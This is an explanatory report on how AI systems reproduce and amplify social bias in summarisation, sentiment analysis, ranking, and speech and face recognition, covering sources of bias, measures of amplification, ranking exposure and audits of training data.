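# How AI systems reproduce and amplify social bias in summarisation, sentiment analysis, ranking and recognition

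## The four tasks, the sources of bias and the ways it is measured

Social bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how its outputs describe, score, rank or recognise people of different groups, such as women and men or speakers of different dialects. Most current systems learn from records of what people have written, said, photographed or decided. A training program adjusts a statistical model until its outputs fit those records. The records come from unequal societies and cover some people far more than others, so a model that fits them well may reproduce the inequality in new decisions. A *disparity* is any measured difference between groups in a system's errors, scores, ranks or wording. Finding a disparity does not establish its cause, which may be innocent.

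### What each system takes in and gives out

A summariser condenses one or more long texts into a short one. Bias can enter when it selects which facts to keep and when it rewords them. A summary of interview notes might omit a woman's patents, or it might mention them but call her "supportive" while describing a man with the same notes as "inventive".

A sentiment classifier rates the tone of a text, usually with a label such as positive or negative, or a number on a scale. O'Connor (2025), in *Text Classification*, describes the task as learning a function from a text *x* to a label *y* on a finite list, with reviews as the typical material. Names and dialect words in the text can change the score, even though identifying the writer is not part of the task.

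A ranker takes a request and a set of items, computes a score for each item and sorts them. The scores matter only for the order they produce. *Exposure* is the attention an item is likely to receive because of its position, and it falls steeply down the list. If a recruiter reads only the top ten of 500 applications, a tiny difference in score between tenth and eleventh place determines whether an application is read. A single large language model can now summarise, judge tone and rank, so a skew from its training may appear in all three tasks.

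*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines speech recognition as mapping a sound wave to a string of words. A face recogniser computes a similarity score for two photographs of faces and accepts them as the same person if the score exceeds a threshold. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the passport photograph, while a police search compares one face with a whole database and returns a list of candidates. British police forces run about 25,000 such searches a month over some 19 million custody photographs, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. Trained operators then inspect the candidates.

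### From old files to new decisions

Suppose a company uses ten years of its own hiring files to train software that sorts job applications. Amazon built a similar tool and abandoned it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) divides the making of such a system into steps and describes how the choices at each step can lead to harm.

The team first decides whether the data should cover everyone who applied or only those who got an interview, and what to record about them. Some of the recorded facts, such as degrees and years of experience, become inputs. One becomes the *label*, which the model learns to predict, for example "hired or not" or a manager's rating. The team then sets some of the files aside for testing and trains the model on the rest, usually by minimising its average error. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. After testing,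 somebody has to choose the threshold above which an applicant gets an interview, a step that is easy to overlook. Finally, recruiters use the tool on applicants who may be quite unlike those in the old files.

Developers first train language models on bulk text to predict the next word, which builds general knowledge and fluency. *Post-training* follows, using instructions, human preferences and rewards. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in a question-and-answer format, preference tuning reshapes whole responses by contrasting them with one another, and reinforcement learning improves the model on questions with checkable answers. A person's judgement that one answer is better than another is also a label, so post-training can add a skew of its own. It can also shrink or reverse a skew that the model learned from the bulk text.

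### Where bias enters

*Historical bias* arises before data collection. Even accurate data carry it when the world they record was unequal. If the company promoted few women, its files will correctly show few women with senior titles, and a tool that rewards senior titles will favour men. Whether the data's accuracy justifies this result is a question of values. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, pointed out that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and asked whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that number. Google had by then changed its results to show a higher share of women.

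*Representation bias* arises during data collection, when some groups are scarce or missing in the data. Even a sample that matches the population can have this bias. For example, if pregnant people make up 5% of patients, a representative medical dataset will give a model little data to learn from about them.

*Label bias* is a skew, introduced at labelling, in the human judgements or stand-in measures that a model learns to predict. Suresh and Guttag call it "measurement bias", a term that also covers badly measured inputs. Their standard example is the risk score for criminal defendants. Nobody can observe crime directly, so developers use arrests instead. But police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there.

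It is useful to distinguish the sources of bias because they need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model, trained on human ratings, seldom predicts that women are suitable. He adds many more women to the data, but the model's predictions don't change.

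The framework's notation shows why. Let *X* be what the company would like to know about applicants, and *Y* their true suitability. A sampling function *s* selects the people who end up in the files. Two more functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into what the files hold: *X′*, a CV, and *Y′*, a manager's rating. Training produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*. A final function, *h*, combines the output of *f* with whatever else the recruiter knows to produce a decision. Collecting more CVs changes only *s*. If the fault lies in *t*, because managers rate women too low, the ratings paired with the new CVs will have the same fault. Historical bias is in *X* and *Y* themselves, so more data of the same sort will not remove it either, though a team may be able to offset it by deliberately over-sampling some cases.

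The 2021 version of the framework lists four more sources, which arise later in the pipeline. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. When researchers hired local experts to read the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago, some apparently aggressive phrases proved to be lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias comes from modelling choices. Compressing a model to save memory, for instance, tends to reduce its accuracy more on rare cases than on common ones. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, two common face benchmarks, so a product could fail on these women with little effect on its score. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a score meant to predict reoffending to help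 set the length of a sentence.

### Prejudice, skewed data and cultural dominance

People use "biased data" to describe several different problems, which the hiring tool illustrates. Prejudice affects the tool in two ways. Managers who thought less of women gave them lower ratings (label bias) and promoted fewer of them, which left real differences in later CVs (historical bias). Data can also be skewed without prejudice. If the company recruited for years at three nearby universities, its files contain few older applicants, and the tool will be bad at judging them because it has too few examples.

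*Cultural dominance* occurs when a few languages, countries and outlooks prevail in data and tests and so become the default. Suppose the tool uses a language model trained mostly on English text written in the United States. That text mentions Ohio State University far more often than the University of Ibadan, and American job titles far more often than Nigerian ones. The tool may then assess Nigerian applicants' CVs poorly, even if the company has plenty of Nigerian applicants on file and its managers rated them fairly. Suresh and Guttag have no separate name for this. In their scheme, it would be a mixture of representation, aggregation and evaluation bias.

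About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did markedly worse on images of, for example, bridegrooms from Pakistan or India. Test data can be skewed too. LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of recorded audiobooks, has an easier half labelled "clean", with accents closer to US English. According to Jurafsky and Martin, its makers ran a recogniser trained on people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud and put the speakers it transcribed with the fewest errors in the clean half. A low error rate on that half therefore partly reflects how closely the speakers resemble those an older American system could already transcribe well.

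### Copying a skew and enlarging it

Suppose the files hold equal numbers of equally qualified men and women, and that managers hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of ten percentage points. A tool that recommends men and women at those same rates shows *reproduction*, a disparity about as large as the one in its training data. A tool that recommends 36% of men and 14% of women shows *bias amplification*, a larger disparity in the same direction. This can happen when a model turns a modest difference in likelihood into a yes or a no. If a tool recommends more women than men, the skew has reversed.

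Researchers need to measure bias in both the training data and the output to tell whether a model copied the bias or amplified it. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can usually measure only the output.

### Unequal treatment, unequal error and two kinds of harm

A *matched-input test* changes only a group signal, such as a name or pronoun, and compares the outputs. For example, a company could give its hiring tool the same CV under the names Claire and Daniel. If the scores differ consistently over many such pairs, the tool treats otherwise identical CVs unequally. To measure unequal error, the company would also have to follow up how applicants performed in the job. It might find that the tool had rejected 10% of the good male applicants and 20% of the good female applicants.

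A tool can pass either check and fail the other. One that isn't given names will score Claire and Daniel alike, yet it may still misjudge women more often than men, for example because it treats a career break as a lack of commitment. For speech, researchers mostly have to compare errors, because two dialects make different sound waves and there is often no identical input to test. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal, or justifiably different, across groups. The paper measures performance because tests of real-world outcomes are hard to build, and on the expectation that gaps in performance will lead to harm later. That expectation is reasonable, but confirming it requires checking the outcomes.

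Researchers commonly distinguish two types of harm. *Allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as interviews or loans, from a group. *Representational harm* occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. One output can cause both. Suresh and Guttag cite a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records beside searches for African American names. These advertisements spread a stereotype to everyone who searches, which is a representational harm, and they also cause an allocative harm if a lender sees one and turns down the applicant. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists under-representation, denigration and failures of recognition among the forms of representational harm.

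*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) argues that vision and language systems are less prone to allocative harm because they do not typically allocate opportunities. The claim fits image tagging, but is much less apt for a language model that sorts CVs or a face search that puts someone on a list of suspects.

Whether allocative or representational harms have been studied more depends on the literature surveyed. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) finds that researchers have examined allocative harms in greater depth. It offers the plausible explanation that these harms are immediate and easy to count, while representational harms affect people's beliefs slowly and often underlie the allocative ones. In language technology, the survey *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) found the opposite. It sorted papers by the harm that their techniques addressed, and listed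 four under allocation and more than forty under stereotyping.

### Three error rates

*Word error rate* is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which the recogniser substituted six words, inserted three and dropped one. Those ten errors give a rate of 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. Every word has the same weight, so dropping "Tuesday" raises the rate as much as dropping "of".

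Error rates from different recordings are hard to compare. Around 2023–4, good speech recognition systems got roughly 5.8% of words wrong in telephone conversations between strangers, 16.2% in interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% at dinner parties with distant microphones. Dialect may well explain some of the gap between the first two figures, but the setting and the recording also differ, and we can't tell from these figures alone how much each contributes.

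For faces, the *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts as one person. Before comparing groups, NIST, the US standards institute, sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or three wrong acceptances in 100,000 comparisons, as *FRTE Demographics* explains. False match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because some groups were scarce in the training images. The opposite error, failing to match two photographs of the same person, depends heavily on picture quality, and poor lighting of dark skin alone can cause it.

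The *false positive identification rate* is the share of database searches for a person who is not in the database that still return a candidate. NIST gives a rule of thumb for estimating it when the false match rate is the same for every group, which is to multiply the false match rate by the number of people in the database. A false match rate of 0.00003 gives a false positive identification rate of about 3% in a database of 1,000 people. With 19 million photographs, the same false match rate would produce about 570 wrong candidates per search, which is why large databases need much stricter thresholds. The rule fails for search software that does more than run one comparison after another, and NIST wants such software tested separately.

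The disparity measured in a face recogniser depends on the threshold used, so a figure for it means little unless the threshold is also reported. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a British test by the National Physical Laboratory, used 401 recruited subjects and a database of about 180,000 photographs. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, on the software's own scale, the software made no mistakes for any group. At a threshold of 2010, 5% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although with so few subjects the variation by ethnicity and gender fell just short of statistical significance. At a threshold of 7727 there were no false candidates, but the software found only 92.5% of the Black subjects who were in the database, compared with 97.4%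 of the Asian subjects, a statistically significant difference.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use mathematical theory to work out the conditions under which a model would copy or enlarge the gap in the hiring company's files, but they have to examine the data to find out whether those conditions hold. They can study the files to see who is in them, and if they also retrain the model on a different mix of people and the gap changes, they have good grounds for calling the mix a cause.

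Matched-input tests work very well for the narrower question of whether the name alone changes the score, and they do not require knowing who would have been good at the job. However, invented CVs may not resemble those the tool processes in practice. Error rates on real people avoid this problem. They show how often the tool fails each group but not why, and they are only as reliable as the record of the right answer. If that record is the manager's rating, the test contains the same label bias.

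Observing a system in use shows what happened to actual applicants, but the model, the recruiters and the company's rules all act at once, so an outsider can seldom tell which of them produced the result. To isolate the human part, researchers run experiments in which they give recruiters a skewed ranking and see whether they correct it, ignore it or follow it.

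## Theory: why a model can copy or enlarge a skew in its data

Training searches for the model with the smallest average error on the training data, and a developer then turns the model's scores into decisions or a ranked list. Simple arithmetic shows how either step can preserve or enlarge a disparity, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

### Minimising the average error

Suppose 90% of a company's old job applications come from group A and 10% from group B, and the training program must choose between two rules by picking the one with the lower average error. The first rule misjudges 5% of applicants from A and 25% of those from B. The second misjudges 10% of both. The program picks the first, because its average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, compared with 10% for the second. Group B ends up with five times A's error rate because its small share of the data gives its errors little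 weight in the average. If B's share is *p*, the first rule's average error is 5% + 20% × *p*, which stays below 10% until B makes up a quarter of the applications.

A third rule that worked well for both groups would remove the conflict. It arises when the groups need somewhat different rules and the model has too little capacity, or too few examples of B, to learn both.

Training a model consists of many small adjustments, each of which lowers its average error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *BRIDGE the Gap* that a group's influence on each adjustment is proportional to its share of the data. They studied software that scores short answers in a Californian science test. Top-scoring answers by students still learning English made up less than 1% of all answers, so they had almost no influence on what the model learned to treat as a top answer. On five test questions, the gap in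 top scores between these students and the rest was 3.4% to 9.0% wider in the model's scores than in the human scores.

The team had trained the model on 1% of the available answers to imitate a small test, and a model with more data might do better. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners reduced the widening on four questions (only barely on one of them) and slightly increased it on the fifth. Results varied a good deal between training runs. The shortage of data probably contributes to the effect, but this experiment doesn't show that it fully explains it.

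Amplification does not require one group to be scarce in the data, either. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analysed linear models mathematically, comparing one model trained on both groups with a separate model for each. They define amplification as the gap in error between the groups under the shared model divided by the gap under the separate models. This ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large. Stopping training early or penalising large weights can reduce it. Real neural networks are not linear, and the researchers warn that some of the mechanisms may differ in them.

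### Turning likelihoods into decisions

A model that estimates probabilities well can still enlarge a skew when it has to choose a single answer. Suppose 67% of the cooks in a collection of photographs are women, and the cook's gender is impossible to make out in 40% of the photographs, which have the same mix of women and men as the rest. The model labels the clear photographs correctly. For the ambiguous ones, its best guess is always "woman", which is right 67% of the time. It therefore labels 0.6 × 67% + 40%, or about 80%, of the cooks as women.

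The model could instead guess "woman" for a random 67% of the ambiguous photographs. That would keep the overall share of women at 67%, but only 56% of the guesses would be right (0.67² + 0.33²). A developer who chooses the more accurate model therefore also chooses the one that amplifies the skew.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported the founding result in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a recogniser on imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions. (The paper's abstract describes the same result as a gap between women and men that grew from 33% to 68%.) The majority gender's share rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in COCO, another image set. But fewer than half of the activities showed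 any amplification. In one of the worst cases, "serving", men were 40% of the servers in the training data and 12% in the predictions.

Ambiguous photographs alone could explain the 84% only if about half of the cooking pictures were ambiguous. That is conceivable for this recogniser, which named the activity and filled a role correctly only 24% of the time. A more accurate recogniser could amplify the skew less.

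Zhao and colleagues also found more amplification where the initial skew was larger. In the simple example, amplification instead shrinks as the skew grows, because it is 40% of the minority's share. But real photographs usually contain partial clues. A mild skew pushes the model towards the majority label only when those clues are nearly balanced, while a strong skew overrides even fairly good evidence for the minority label. The effect fades when the skew is so extreme that few minority cases remain to mislabel.

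### Measuring amplification and its direction

For any outcome with a rate in two groups, such as being hired, the usual formula is:

*amplification = disparity in the model's output − disparity in the data*

The hiring tool turned rates of 30% for men and 20% for women into 36% and 14%, so its amplification is 22 − 10 = 12 percentage points. A negative value means the model reduced or reversed the disparity. Wang and colleagues point out that the change in each group's rate equals the share of the group the model wrongly approves minus the share it wrongly rejects. A model that makes no errors therefore cannot amplify a disparity.

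Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, noticed that the measure used by Zhao and colleagues merges two different faults. A recogniser may see a woman and wrongly infer that she is painting, or see a painting and wrongly infer that the person is a woman. With *A* for the group and *T* for the task, their measure starts from one of two changes:

- *A → T*: P(predicted *T* | *A*) − P(*T* | *A*)
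- *T → A*: P(predicted *A* | *T*) − P(*A* | *T*)

The next step is to check whether the group and the task occur together in the data more often than chance would produce, that is, whether P(*A* and *T*) > P(*A*) × P(*T*). If they do, the change keeps its sign. Otherwise the sign flips, so that strengthening an existing pattern always counts as positive. The final score is the average over all pairs of group and task.

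Suppose 30 of 40 women (75%) and 10 of 40 men (25%) in a dataset are painting. A model that predicts 85% and 15% has moved each rate ten points in the direction of the existing pattern, so its *A → T* score is 0.10. The simpler formula gives 0.20 because it adds the two changes instead of averaging them.

Zhao and colleagues found that men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky later separated errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. They found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men but predicted men too often in pictures of keyboards, so the increase came from its gender predictions.

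The model guessed "man" too often, labelling 75.6% of the COCO pictures that way when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold for "man" until the two shares matched, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 on the measure of Zhao and colleagues. The underlying model had not changed, so this is strong evidence that turning its scores into hard decisions caused most of the measured effect in COCO.

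Wang and Russakovsky recommend training several models and reporting the spread of their results, because models that differ only in the random numbers used in training can be equally accurate and still differ noticeably in amplification.

### When classifiers amplify

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied the problem with artificial groups so that they could set the skew exactly. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and other things, randomly divided the kinds of object into two classes, and inverted some of the pictures to create two groups. For example, they could invert 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other.

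Amplification appeared consistently at intermediate levels of skew, and mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. The team tested this by blending two pictures, one indicating the group and the other the class. Networks amplified the skew when the group picture was much more visible than the class picture, and dampened it in the reverse case.

Changes during training fit this account. Early on, the networks relied on inversion, the quickest way to reduce their error, and amplified the skew strongly. They amplified it less as they learned to recognise the objects. When the team swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the object the group, the networks instead reduced the skew early in training.

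Small networks and very large ones both amplified the skew more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks can learn only the easy cue, while large ones have room to use both cues and become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very small training sets, probably because the networks never learned the skew. The weight penalty that gave the best accuracy differed from the one that gave the least amplification, so a developer may have to accept slightly lower accuracy or slightly more amplification.

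A hiring tool looks vulnerable on this account, because it is much easier to tell gender from a first name than suitability from a CV. But this is an extrapolation, since Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers with two classes and two artificial groups.

### Amplification that comes from the comparison

Some reported amplification may come from comparing the wrong things. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, a program that produces pictures from written prompts, with its public training data. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in 10% of the pictures the model generated for engineers. Across 62 occupations, the skew was 12.6 percentage points larger in the output than in the data.

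But caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. They specified it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A test prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't specify gender, so the fair comparison is with images whose captions also leave it out. Women made up 10% of the engineers in those images, the same share as in the model's output.

Removing captions with gender words reduced average amplification to 8.7 points. Choosing captions that also resembled the prompts in wording reduced it to 4.4. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7. That last figure understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions state the gender. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.1 points.

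The objection therefore explains most, but not all, of the apparent amplification in this model. It also explains the cause without changing the result, since people do write short prompts and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten.

A trained image model's amplification can vary even with the prompt fixed, because settings chosen after training can alter the bias, as the threshold for "man" did in COCO. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed only the settings used to generate pictures. Making a model follow its prompt more strongly pushed the output towards the typical case and increased the skew, while weaker guidance could reduce the skew below that of the data. With a later version of Stable Diffusion and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of pictures matching the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to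 98.7%, depending on the number of generation steps.

### Predicting biased labels accurately

A model can also do harm with no amplification and no measured errors. Suppose 40% of male and 40% of female applicants would do a job well, but managers gave good ratings to 40% of the men and only 30% of the women, overlooking one suitable woman in four. A model that predicts these ratings perfectly has an accuracy of 100% and an amplification of zero, but it rejects a quarter of the suitable women. If a second model identified every suitable applicant, its predictions would differ from the ratings for 10% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, its measured accuracy would be 95%, so a company choosing by accuracy would choose the first model.

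Measures of amplification are limited because they do not count a disparity that the model merely copied, as *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold. But at every realistic threshold, the share of people who did not reoffend but had been labelled high-risk differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared.

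The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to amplify bias or reduce it. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, then compared its answers with several baselines. The model amplified gender bias by 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", by 0.037 relative to English Wikipedia, which was part of its training data, and by −0.125 relative to US employment statistics. Only the Wikipedia comparison comes close to measuring how training changed the skew in the data. The other two are also reasonable, but they measure how the output differs from an ideal and from the labour market.

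### Small score gaps and large exposure gaps

Ranking can produce a large disparity from scores that hardly differ. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate this with six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. An applicant's score is the share of employers who would consider that person relevant. A standard assumption is that the attention paid to position *j* is 1/log₂(1 + *j*), which gives the following figures for a version of their example:

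| Position | Applicant | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's average score is 0.81 and the women's is 0.78, less than 4% lower. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, about 45% lower. (Singh and Joachims write "30% less", which is close to the absolute difference of 0.32.) Relative to their scores, the men receive 1.75 times as much exposure as the women.

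The women would have lost as much exposure if they had scored just 0.001 below the lowest man, because exposure depends only on the order of the scores. Singh and Joachims note that a gap of 0.03 could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women, so a prejudice that few employers hold could reduce the exposure of every woman on the list. The effect is strongest when one group's scores cluster just below the other's. If men and women alternated, starting with a man, average exposure would be 0.63 for men and 0.47 for women.

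Singh and Joachims propose showing different employers different orders, with probabilities chosen to share exposure more evenly. In their example, giving men and women equal average exposure reduced a standard measure of the list's usefulness by only 0.4%. The loss in usefulness depends heavily on the scores. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would still place an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second position. They also consider making exposure proportional to each group's average score, which avoids rewarding tiny differences but still takes large ones into account.

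### Why deleting the group label is not enough

Deleting gender from the data often fails to remove the skew because other features, known as *proxies*, carry some of the same information. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied for a job, and managers hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Suppose also that 50% of the women and 10% of the men had a career break on their CV, but the managers ignored the breaks, so that within each gender people with and without one were hired at the same rate.

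A model given only the breaks can still use them to predict hiring. Of the applicants with a break, 21.7% were hired, compared with 26.4% of those without, only because a larger share of the first group are women. If the tool recommends everyone whose predicted chance exceeds 25%, it will recommend 90% of the men and 50% of the women. Applying a hard cutoff to a weak proxy therefore quadruples the gap, from ten points in the data to forty in the recommendations. Deleting gender still helped, because a model with access to it would have recommended every man and no women at the same threshold.

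Real inputs contain many proxies for group membership. Wang and colleagues' science-test model received only the text of each answer. Even among answers with the same score, the team could often tell from a language model's internal representation of the text whether the writer was an English learner. Given one answer from each group, a simple classifier would pick the learner's about 80% of the time. Hall and colleagues never gave their networks a group label either, but the networks learned to infer it from the pixels.

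Hiding the most direct evidence can also make a model rely more on other cues. Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in the COCO pictures and trained models to recognise objects and gender. *T → A* amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049 when the people were fully masked, because the models used the surrounding objects to guess gender. *A → T* amplification fell because fewer visible signs of gender remained to influence object recognition.

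A developer who deletes the label also cannot tell which applicants are women, and so cannot measure the disparity or choose the threshold, network size or weight penalty that would reduce it.

### Which mechanism dominates

These derivations show what can happen under stated conditions, but they don't show which mechanism matters most in a particular product. Several mechanisms may also act together. A hiring tool may learn from biased ratings, make more errors about a group that is scarce in its training data, and then magnify both problems when it ranks candidates. An outside observer sees only that women appear lower on the list.

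The company itself could learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as the threshold or the mix of training examples, but neither change would correct a biased label.

Language models add further training stages at which a bias may be copied or enlarged. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias through a different mechanism, and that researchers have not traced these effects through the whole process. Model-written text in new training data might compound a bias or make it harder to detect. Biderman and colleagues also know of no training method that reliably makes an image generator, for example, show women in each profession at their actual rate in the US workforce. Putting women into the training data at that rate is not sufficient.

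## Studies of training data: who is in them and what happens when the mix is changed

An audit of training data counts who and what is in a collection. It takes far fewer resources than changing the collection and retraining a model, so most of what we know about training data comes from audits.

### Pictures of weddings and soap

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced the country of origin of about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, a public collection released in 2016. Of these, more than 32% came from the United States, and six North American and European countries together supplied 60%. China and India, the two most populous countries, supplied 1% and 2%. ImageNet had an even larger American share, although the team could trace fewer of its pictures.

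The team then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms, among other things, from their own communities. Classifiers trained on either collection were far less likely to recognise these bridegrooms than those in the standard test pictures. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them "chain mail", and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment". When the team mapped which parts of the misread pictures the classifier had relied on, the map highlighted the face rather than the clothes in every case they checked, which suggests that unfamiliar clothing was not the main cause. For some other kinds of picture, the classifiers did about equally well across countries, so a collection's overall national mix isn't enough to predict which categories they will recognise poorly.

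Web search engines use image classifiers, so pictures that a classifier could not recognise may never have reached the Hyderabad test. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, avoided this problem by using Dollar Street, a set of photographs that a team took in 264 homes in 54 countries. The set also includes each family's income. They tested five commercial services, including Amazon's and Google's, and one model trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if any of the system's first five guesses matched the label.

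All six systems were worse at recognising household goods from poorer homes. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for families living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six mistook the soap in one Nepalese home for food. These figures describe products from February 2019 and are weak evidence about current ones.

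DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the popular image collections contain few scenes from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The other is that the makers of these collections usually started from a list of English nouns and gathered web pictures tagged with them, which leaves out, for example, a wedding photograph tagged only in Hindi. Searches for the same thing in English and Hindi on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, returned visibly different pictures. If language is a cause, gathering more pictures from India with English search words would only partly help. Both causes are plausible, but the team did not retrain a model to test either.

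Some of the gap may also come from how the pictures are labelled. Dollar Street labels certain objects by their use, so in a poor home a pot that keeps things cool can be labelled "refrigerator", and a straw mat can be labelled "bed". A system that answers "mat" has recognised the object but may still be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by giving each picture two further labels, the object's ordinary name ("straw mat") and its function ("object used for sleeping"). Testers can then tell whether a system fails to recognise the mat or recognises it but does not associate it with sleeping. More pictures of mats would help with the first problem, but the second is a case of cultural dominance, and the system needs to learn that a bed is not always a piece of furniture.

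### Women's ages in pictures and text

Some groups are scarce in face collections, as dark-skinned women were in Adience and IJB-A. A collection can also include many people from a group but show an unrepresentative selection of them. In UTK, a set of about 20,000 faces from across the web, the women are on average 5.1 years younger than the men, according to age-estimating software. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) also found that women were younger than men in almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from YouTube, Flickr, Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the growing use of pictures online makes gender bias worse.

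For celebrities, the 2025 study used real ages, taken from public biographies and dated photographs. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google Images. The pictures are accurate, and the age gap comes from whom the entertainment industry hires and whom the public looks up, so it is almost entirely historical bias.

For ordinary occupations, the team compared Google Images with the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but the men were older in Google's pictures. The comparison is rough because the census does not publish age and gender together for each occupation. The team therefore had to compare whole industries, and women may be younger in some jobs within an industry where they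 are older overall.

The same association appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, social categories such as "cook" or "chairman of the board" that were more closely associated with men also tended to be more closely associated with old age. The correlation across 3,495 categories was 0.87, and eight other language models showed a similar pattern.

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for applicants with female or male names in 54 occupations. The women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave higher marks to older applicants, and age helped men more than women. But among young applicants, it scored women above men. Newer models also often favour women in hiring tests.

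Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification, but OpenAI has not published the training data, so it is unknown whether this is amplification in the strict sense. ChatGPT distorted women's ages relative to the census, but it may have copied, enlarged or reduced the gap found on the web.

### How much of the text is English

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and from datasets that others have shared on the platform Hugging Face. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the languages in both with the world's speakers:

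| Language | Common Crawl pages | Hugging Face data by volume | World's speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 57.4% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 0.2% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 0.2% | 4.1% |

English makes up more than 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face, because another 29.8% consists of multilingual datasets that include English. Relative to its number of speakers, Japanese is even more over-represented in Common Crawl than English, while Arabic has about a sixth of the share that would match its number of speakers. Common Crawl calls English over-represented, and in December 2024 it started a project that asks speakers of other languages for help.

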